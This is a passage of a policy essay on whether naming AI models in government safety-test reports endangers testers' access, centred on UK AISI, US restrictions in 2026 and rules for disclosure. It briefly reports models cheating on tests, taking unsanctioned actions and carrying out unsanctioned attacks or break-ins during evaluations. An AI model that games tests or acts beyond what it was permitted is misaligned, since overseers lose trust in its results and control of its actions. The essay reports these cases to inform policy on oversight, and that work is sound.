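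In April 2026 Anthropic gave UK AISI an unusual privilege. The institute was the only government organization outside the United States that received Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also been one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a transcript of the debate. (Fable is Anthropic's version of the same class of model for general sale.)

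OpenAI released o1 only 16 days after the report on Claude, so it could hardly have reconsidered the testing of o1 in response. But it has had many chances to withdraw from testing since then. UK AISI published cheating rates for three OpenAI models in July 2026 and attributed two unsanctioned actions to one of them in August. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September.

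A likely reason is that UK AISI's testing is very useful to developers, who have few better options if they want outside specialists to look for faults. The institute has £360 million in government funding, according to The Star, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

Other companies signed agreements with UK AISI after it began naming models. UK AISI announced on its blog a research agreement with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft on 5 May 2026. The Microsoft collaboration, which covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, came within weeks of the named evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so Microsoft had recent examples of the kind of publication it might be agreeing to.

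These agreements are weaker evidence than they look. An agreement to do research together isn't necessarily a promise to hand over unreleased models. Also, none of the named reports discussed so far has a Google or Microsoft model as its main subject, so the two companies had seen the institute name their rivals but had not yet received a bad report themselves.

### The American controls of June 2026

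On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order included Anthropic's foreign staff, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*.

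Read literally, the order covered British government testers, though they had access to both models before release. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic planned to reopen Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, but it had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organizations, with the government's approval. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized the administration for repeatedly changing course.

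Lutnick justified the order on national security grounds, and RUSI also cites a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. This gave developers a reason to fear bad findings even if nobody publishes them, because a government that learns of a jailbreak in private can still cut a model off from most of the world's customers. That could cost the developer far more than embarrassing results in a technical report.

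### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, only for a set of American organizations. The technology site tbreak reported that the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners in the US and abroad.

On 9 September the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its launch. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı* explains that British testers could still use Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but stricter protections. Fable 5.1 is a poor substitute because those protections would interfere with tests of dangerous capabilities.

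The news raised fears among British officials that UK AISI would stop getting the most advanced models, according to a government source quoted in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, but they had no confirmation, and Anthropic declined to comment. In August the Financial Times had already reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a wider British fear that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

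UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that the institute lacked access to the model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organization outside the United States had access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that the institute was in daily contact with Anthropic and other companies. He also pointed out that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In the passages the press quoted, he attributed the lack of access to the testers' location and did not say who had decided on the restriction.

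Around the same time, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It therefore did not cut off every foreign government body from its advanced models.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold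 new AI models* (2026) that the official added, "They're American companies," and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg on the request, but a British official confirmed Politico's story, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the story on enikos.gr, says Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. It also says the companies had to either withhold models from one of the world's best-funded government testers or risk angering the White House.

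A developer takes on that risk by submitting a model, whatever the testers find or publish. Suppose the developer in the earlier example rates the harm of angering the White House at 8. The downside of submitting a model that won't be named then rises from 3 to 11, which is more than the 10 that testing is worth, so the developer would refuse even with anonymity.

It is unclear how new the request was. The American official described a standing policy, while Bloomberg's story called it a change. GPT-6 Astra fits a standing policy if the American review came first. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that review a "productive process" on 2 September. UK AISI tested the model before its public release at about that time. The executive order of June 2026 also puts the American government ahead of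 other trusted partners. Mythos 5.1 was different because American organizations were already using it while UK AISI still had no access.

It is also unclear how many models UK AISI missed. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Kelly called the request the institute's second blow of the month, but de Zoete is known to have acknowledged missing only Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express.

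### The minister's announcement in October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest model. In a speech at Imperial College London, he said that the British government had spent several weeks working with the US government and the companies to "retain" early access, according to The Tribune. They had held talks at several places, including a gathering of AI developers in Scotland and the UN General Assembly in New York.

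It was not entirely clear from the announcement what access the British had secured. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether the institute now had Mythos 5.1. Asked about access, he said that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. But he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

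The evidence for OpenAI's continued cooperation is stronger. On 1 December UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra with their safeguards disabled, which would have required OpenAI's help. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to solve the simulated network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so the testers had more than brief access to the models. Mythos 5.1 remains the doubtful case, since UK AISI's blog had listed no evaluation of it by 26 October.

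### Whether the publications played a part

None of the officials or companies quoted in this coverage blamed UK AISI's publications for the interruption. Dünya found the contrast between the missing Mythos 5.1 and the institute's August report on Mythos 5 striking, but did not call the report the cause. IT Pro mentioned the same report only as background.

The order of events in 2026 gives some grounds for suspicion about Anthropic and much less about OpenAI:

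| Date | Access | UK AISI's named findings |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives UK AISI Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's strong cyber skills |
| June | US order bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | |
| July | | Cheating rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| August | | 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Early September | Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to US organizations; OpenAI lets UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra | |
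| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | |
| 28 September | | Unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations |
| 12 October | Minister announces access to the latest models | |
| 1 December | | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solve Zero Energy |

The August report was least favorable to Anthropic, and Anthropic withheld the next model in the same line. According to Minval Politika, the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, so another embarrassing finding would have come at an especially bad time.

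But Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every organization outside the United States, not just the one that had criticized its predecessor. OpenAI gave UK AISI its strongest model before release, even though its models had also appeared in the July and August reports. UK AISI published an unflattering result about that model on 28 September, during the dispute over access, and the December results show that OpenAI did not cut the institute off afterward. American policy explains all of this more easily than a grievance over publicity does. The administration had already restricted Anthropic's models by nationality in June, before the August report.

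The incident behind the August report could have affected access even if UK AISI had never written about it. A developer might reasonably hold back a stronger model until the testers had secured their systems. Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July, after break-ins by its own models. On 1 October UK AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. But concern about UK AISI's security would not explain why Anthropic excluded all the other foreign organizations, and nobody involved has publicly cited that concern as a reason.

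Anthropic may still have had mixed motives. It could explain the break from British testing by the American restrictions alone, so it would not have needed to admit that it also welcomed the break, if it did.

### Concessions that outsiders would not see

A developer that dislikes publicity can set conditions for testing rather than refuse it, such as seeing a draft, delaying publication or keeping certain scores private. The British government has not published the terms on which it kept its access in October 2026.

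UK AISI's blog lists no joint report with its American counterpart on an American company's unreleased model after the o1 report of December 2024. The UK institute's next post about a named pre-release model appeared 11 months later, although private testing continued throughout. Anthropic and OpenAI may have asked for fewer reports. But in the same period a new US administration took office, renamed the American institute and had it publish on Chinese models, which could have ended the series without any request from the companies.

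A developer can also publish its own account of outside tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, including tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer that writes up the results chooses the wording and how much to include.

Unpublished findings make it even harder to judge whether naming is harmless. Suppose testers find serious faults in four of ten models, and developers persuade them to keep three of those four reports private. Readers would see seven reports, one of them bad, and might conclude that one model in seven has a serious fault, when four in ten do. They might also see that all the developers still submit models and conclude that naming has done the testers no harm. UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025 and had published named results for far fewer,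 though nothing public indicates that developers blocked the rest.

Companies that never volunteered are even harder to detect. When UK AISI has named closed models, it has nearly always focused on Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The government will not say whether xAI and Meta also give the institute early access. If a company stayed away for fear of being named, the public record would include only developers that were less concerned about publicity.

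The public learned about Mythos 5.1 because British officials spoke to the Financial Times, and the next such case might not leak. Parliament can ask questions, but answers may be slow. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting his committee requested in July. That request was for an inquiry into AI and work, not model access.

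Developers can also reduce access without ending it, for instance by giving testers a model a week before release instead of a month, or by leaving out technical information. In the cheating study of July 2026, UK AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have had ordinary commercial reasons, such as making its models harder to copy. But a count of the models UK AISI tested would include both without showing that its access to them was limited.

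## Which publication rules could keep both public pressure and access?

When a tester decides case by case whether to name a model, the developer can argue over every report, and readers can't tell why a name is missing. A rule fixed in advance would settle the question before anyone knew the result. At least five such rules have precedents or serious proposals, and they differ mainly in who controls whether the model is named.

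| Rule | Who decides whether the name appears | How a developer can still avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that participants may lift | The developer, after seeing its result | Say nothing |
| Naming as a condition of entry | The developer, before the test | Stay out |
| Naming after a fixed period | The tester, on a set date | Refuse early access |
| Naming developers that decline | The government or the tester | Accept testing |
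| Testing or audit required by law | The legislature | Redact the report, as far as the law allows |

### Labels that participants may lift

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the Biometric Technology Rally, a test of systems that photograph people and recognize them. DHS publishes every system's scores under an alias, and each vendor may then reveal its alias to the public. Defense Daily reported that in 2019 a panel from several agencies chose the participants, including 14 image-capture systems and 15 matching systems.

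Vendors that did well have an obvious reason to identify themselves, and several have. DSIAC's *Pushing for Better Biometric Algorithms* identifies the two top scorers of 2018, Crestone and Castle, as NEC and Gemalto. ID Tech Wire's *DHS's Biometric Rally a Success for Gemalto* (2018) reports that Gemalto advertised capturing images of 99.44% of people in under five seconds, compared with an average of 65%. Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally* reports that Paravision announced after the 2022 rally that its software had correctly identified 99.8% of people with three of the four cameras.

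The aliases also let DHS publish a lot of detail. In 2021 it tested 50 combinations of five cameras and ten matching algorithms on 601 volunteers and broke the results down by gender and skin tone, Biometric Update reported. Some vendors might have hesitated to enter a test like that under their own names.

If UK AISI had used this rule in May 2024, Purple's developer could have claimed its good biology score. Green's developer would presumably have stayed silent, and could have done so indefinitely if UK AISI had published no list of participants. If UK AISI had published the unassigned list of names considered earlier, each claim would have left fewer candidates for Green. Once three of the five developers had claimed their results, each of the other two would have had an even chance of being Green's developer. A fourth claim would have identified Green's developer without UK AISI linking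 any developer to a model.

But that leaves the weakest developer in the same position as attributed publication would, and a developer that expects this will be just as reluctant to take part. The rule protects access only while several developers stay silent, and during that time it puts little pressure on any of them.

The tester would also have to confirm each claim, since otherwise two companies could both say they were Purple. It should require that lifting a label reveal all of a model's scores, or developers will advertise only the flattering ones. It might work better for a large customer to require its supplier to disclose its label in confidence before signing a contract. That would put commercial pressure on Green's developer without publicity, but it wouldn't help customers too small to make such a demand.

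### Naming as a condition of entry

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has tested vendors' face recognition software for many years. Vendors submit it voluntarily, knowing that NIST will publish the results under their names. For its 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one matching, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

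Companies kept entering despite results like these, probably because government buyers look at NIST's rankings. A vendor without a score has trouble selling to them, and a vendor that scores poorly can submit a better algorithm some months later.

The 2019 report didn't include Amazon's well-known face recognition service, Rekognition. The company said its cloud service didn't suit NIST's test, which runs software on NIST's own computers. Amazon's software had done badly in Raji and Buolamwini's audit, though on a different task from the ones NIST tested, and outsiders can't tell whether Amazon stayed out for technical reasons or to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders could still test Rekognition because anyone could buy access to it, an option they don't have with an unreleased AI model.

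Agreeing on names at the start has an advantage over what the AI institutes appear to do now, because the developer consents before it knows its score and can't veto being named if the score is bad. The agreement would also have to cover the report's content, since a tester could name the model as promised and publish hardly anything about it. It would have to specify the version too. Vendors can send NIST a prototype that differs from the product they sell, and the version of o1 that the institutes tested in 2024 lacked some of the mitigations planned for release.

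The rule looks weaker for advanced AI, mostly because there are so few developers. NIST could still describe the market if one of 100 companies left, but an AI tester with five developers would lose a fifth of the field. By the earlier calculation about submitting a model, the missing developer is likely to be one with reason to expect a bad finding. Governments could give developers more reason to take part by buying only tested models, as face recognition vendors already expect to some extent for their own products. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes the American scheme of June 2026 as making early access voluntary. The scheme also promises developers confidentiality, so requiring that they be named would conflict with its current terms.

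### Naming after a fixed period for repair and reply

People who find flaws in software often report them privately to the vendor and set a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such reports, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the vendor issues a patch within that time, Project Zero usually publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes anyway.

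The date matters because it attaches consequences to a private report, and the patching research discussed earlier suggests that disclosure speeds vendors up. Project Zero says it reported 376 flaws under the 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021 and that vendors fixed 351 of them.

An AI tester could copy most of this. It would send the developer its findings with a publication date, retest the model if the developer fixed it, and publish the developer's reply. The tester would name the developer whether or not it made a fix, so a developer that acted quickly would get credit. Some developers would have little trouble meeting a deadline, as OpenAI showed when it quickly fixed problems in ChatGPT Agent. Developers could also use their replies to point out mistakes, such as the conflicting cyber scores in the o1 report.

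There are some awkward differences between software flaws and weak safeguards:

- A patch either closes a flaw or doesn't, while stronger safeguards have so far only taken longer to break. The tester would need some other measure of repair, such as how long an expert needs to get past them.
- AI products change quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, which is 84 days later. Under a 90-day rule, a report on Fable 5 could have come out after the company had moved its customers to something else.
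- Waiting is pointless if nobody can make the repair. The institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. Had they waited 90 days, the warning would have come 86 days after people could download the model.

So the delay before publication should depend on the finding. If the test finds a weak safeguard that the developer can strengthen, the tester should wait a few weeks. A high capability score doesn't involve a fault, so the tester could publish it on the day of release. For an open-weight model, the useful time to publish is before the developer releases the weights.

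The precedent's bigger limitation is that it hardly tests the effect on access. Project Zero looks for flaws in products it can obtain without the vendor's permission, so an angry vendor can't do much to stop it. An AI tester can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access, so a deadline would become another condition the developer has to accept, though a milder one than immediate publication.

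### Naming developers that decline

A government could also publish the names of developers that refuse testing. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a committee of British MPs, recommended this in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, eight days after the color-coded results. The committee had seen press reports that some developers were not giving UK AISI early access. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had been unable to get, and why. If any developers had refused, it said, "the government should name them and detail their justification for doing so" (quoted in Computer Weekly).

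The committee asked for a list of refusals. It also asked which models UK AISI had tested before release, what it had found, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to make changes the institute asked for. Answers to the last two questions would have been very useful evidence on whether private reporting works.

A general election was coming, so the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed its recommendation to the next government. The reply appeared in January 2025 in the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government confirmed that it would put the institute on a statutory footing and was still working on access agreements with developers. A year later, ministers were still declining to say which models the institute could use, so the recommendation had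 not become government practice.

#### Why silence can count as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why publicizing refusals could work even when the public doesn't know what a test would have found. Suppose developers know how safe their models are and the public doesn't. Safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a developer can prove its score at no cost. If every developer stays silent, the public values each model at the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by proving its score. Once they do, the average among the silent developers is 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by doing the same. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain, and the public can treat silence as a bad score.

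Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure in 1982, and with a cost the process stops early. Call the cost c and the cutoff t, so that developers above t disclose. The silent ones lie between 0 and t, and the public values them at t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If the disclosure cost c is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4, and the worst 40% of developers stay silent. A developer at 0.5 discloses because it gets 0.3 after subtracting c, more than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. A developer at 0.3 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, no developer discloses. For an AI company, c could include staff time and the risk of handing over an unreleased model.

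All this depends on the public knowing who declined. Suppose the institute invited only half of the developers, and outsiders can't tell the uninvited from the refusers. The uninvited average 0.5, which makes silence look respectable. For every uninvited developer there are t refusers with an average of t/2, so the cutoff now satisfies

t − 0.2 = (0.5 + t²/2) / (1 + t),

which puts t at about 0.63. The worst 63% of the invited developers now stay silent, up from 40%, and the public values a silent developer at about 0.43 instead of 0.2. A refuser can hide among companies that nobody asked.

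British policy leaves the public in roughly that position. In January 2026 the minister refused to give a running commentary on access, treating a company that had cooperated fully the same as one that had never replied to an email. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can, but a missing result has many possible explanations.

The model also oversimplifies by assuming that developers know their scores before testing. A company submitting an AI system for outside testing can only predict its score from its own tests. An honest developer might therefore be surprised by the result, and a cautious one might not take part because it is unsure how its system would score.

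#### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its safety pledges, TIME reported. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) published the letter, which cited the commitments that companies had signed at the Seoul summit.

Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 almost a month after releasing the model to the public. On 28 April, Google updated the report to mention "third party external testers" but didn't identify them, according to a timeline by PauseAI. The parliamentarians also objected that Google wouldn't confirm whether government agencies such as UK AISI had taken part, Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting. It said that UK AISI had tested Gemini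 2.5, but had received the model only after the March release.

So public criticism got an answer that the government itself would not have given. Later events are at least consistent with the pressure having worked. Google gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, according to an MP's question on Parallel Parliament, and in December Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with the institute. But Google had already cooperated more than most developers in 2024, and it may have planned both steps before the letter.

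The Gemini case also shows that "declined" needs a definition. Google let the institute test the model, but too late for the results to affect the release. Other developers might hand over a model on time but with all its safeguards on, which is little use for a capability test.

#### When the refusal isn't the developer's

A list of refusals without reasons could be unfair. American policy is the most likely reason UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but such a list would have put Anthropic alongside any company that was hiding a dangerous model. The committee's request for each developer's justification would help, although a company under pressure from the US government might not feel free to give its real reason.

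A better version would be a register in which the government records, for each major model, when testers got access, which version they received, and what reason the developer gave for any delay or refusal. It could add each entry on the day of the model's release, so that rivals would not learn about an upcoming launch. The entries would contain no test results, so they would not reveal scores or attacks.

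This rule encourages access in a way the others don't, by raising the penalty for refusing a test without changing the penalty for a bad result. In the submission example from the previous section, a named developer took part once the penalty for refusing exceeded 5. A register could provide part of that penalty. Without new legislation, the most promising arrangement is probably to combine the register with agreed naming and a fixed period for repair. A developer that accepted testing would know the terms from the start, and one that refused would have to explain itself in public. Nobody has tried the combination, though, and a developer that gets no commercial benefit from a good relationship with the British government could accept its place on the list.

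### Testing or audit required by law

A legal duty removes the developer's choice about whether to be examined. The Illinois governor signed such a law on 6 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). The law is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act requires these companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

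The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the developer decides what to redact. The state's attorney general can ask for the report but also gets the redacted version. A developer that fails to publish faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

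The larger gap is that the audit doesn't measure what a model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit relatively modest because it checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. A company with strict rules could therefore fail while one with a vague framework and a less safe model passes easily. The audit would not replace the cyber and biology tests that UK AISI and CAISI run.

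The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. In a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors hired by the plants routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. Illinois has adopted none of these measures.

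Under SB 315, some published information names the company and some does not. The audit reports are attributed, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements. But the state's yearly report on safety incidents, due from 2029, may contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information, and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The public could therefore learn that a company had deviated from its own safety rules without learning that its model had caused an accident.

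A less prominent part of the law comes closer to what the British committee wanted. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company that gave outside evaluators no access would have to disclose that itself, so the public could begin to work out what a lack of published test results means.

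Federal law may change this before the first audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. In November one of its sponsors described a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

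#### The voluntary alternative

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three.

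The accord's outside auditor, who checks whether a company's monitoring and detection work as intended, arguably has a broader brief than the one in Illinois. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes no duty to publish in any of the four layers. The accord also sets no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so customers could hardly compare results even if companies released them. As a publication rule, the accord amounts to private reporting, though that could still lead to repairs, as the institutes' private reports have.

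#### What a law for government testers would need

A law aimed at this problem would give a public institute the right to test advanced models, including versions without safeguards, and require it to publish the results with the developer's name. The British government has said it will place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The firm expected a consultation in spring 2025. In October 2026 ministers were still negotiating for early access.

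Legally requiring companies to give testers access would solve less than it seems to. Testers now depend on companies' goodwill for much of the help they get, such as engineers who explain how a safeguard works and answer questions during the tests. A company that cooperates only because it must can hand over the model with minimal documentation. A British law could override Anthropic's objections, but it could not override an American order like the one of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two models. A developer facing conflicting laws might sell the model elsewhere.

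### Keeping names separate from dangerous detail

Under any of these rules, a publisher can name the model and still withhold the method, as the joint report on Claude did in November 2024. Project Zero went further in July 2025, when it began announcing the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, long before publishing anything an attacker could use. Customers can see from the announcement that a flaw exists and when the deadline falls, and it gives attackers little help beyond showing them where to look.

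Naming a model can be risky if it has an unrepaired weakness that a novice could find in minutes. That is a reason to withhold the name for a few weeks, with a set date for publishing it. Naming a model that scores very high on weapons-related biology could also lead a would-be attacker to choose it, but this worry is weaker than it looks because developers publish such warnings themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

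A tester could publish a range when exact scores are too sensitive. For example, biology results were missing from the named reports of 2024. UK AISI could have stated whether the model did better or worse than experts, without releasing the questions or a breakdown by subject. Customers would have learned more than they did from the missing results, with very little help to an attacker.

Testers could also abuse the security exception, on their own or under pressure from developers, by calling a result "sensitive" when it is only embarrassing. Readers couldn't check, because they wouldn't see the result. The Illinois requirement to give the grounds for each redaction is a sensible start. A stronger check would be to have someone independent of both the institute and the company read the full version and confirm publicly that the withheld parts were dangerous. This could perhaps be a partner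 institute or a few members of a parliamentary committee with security clearance.
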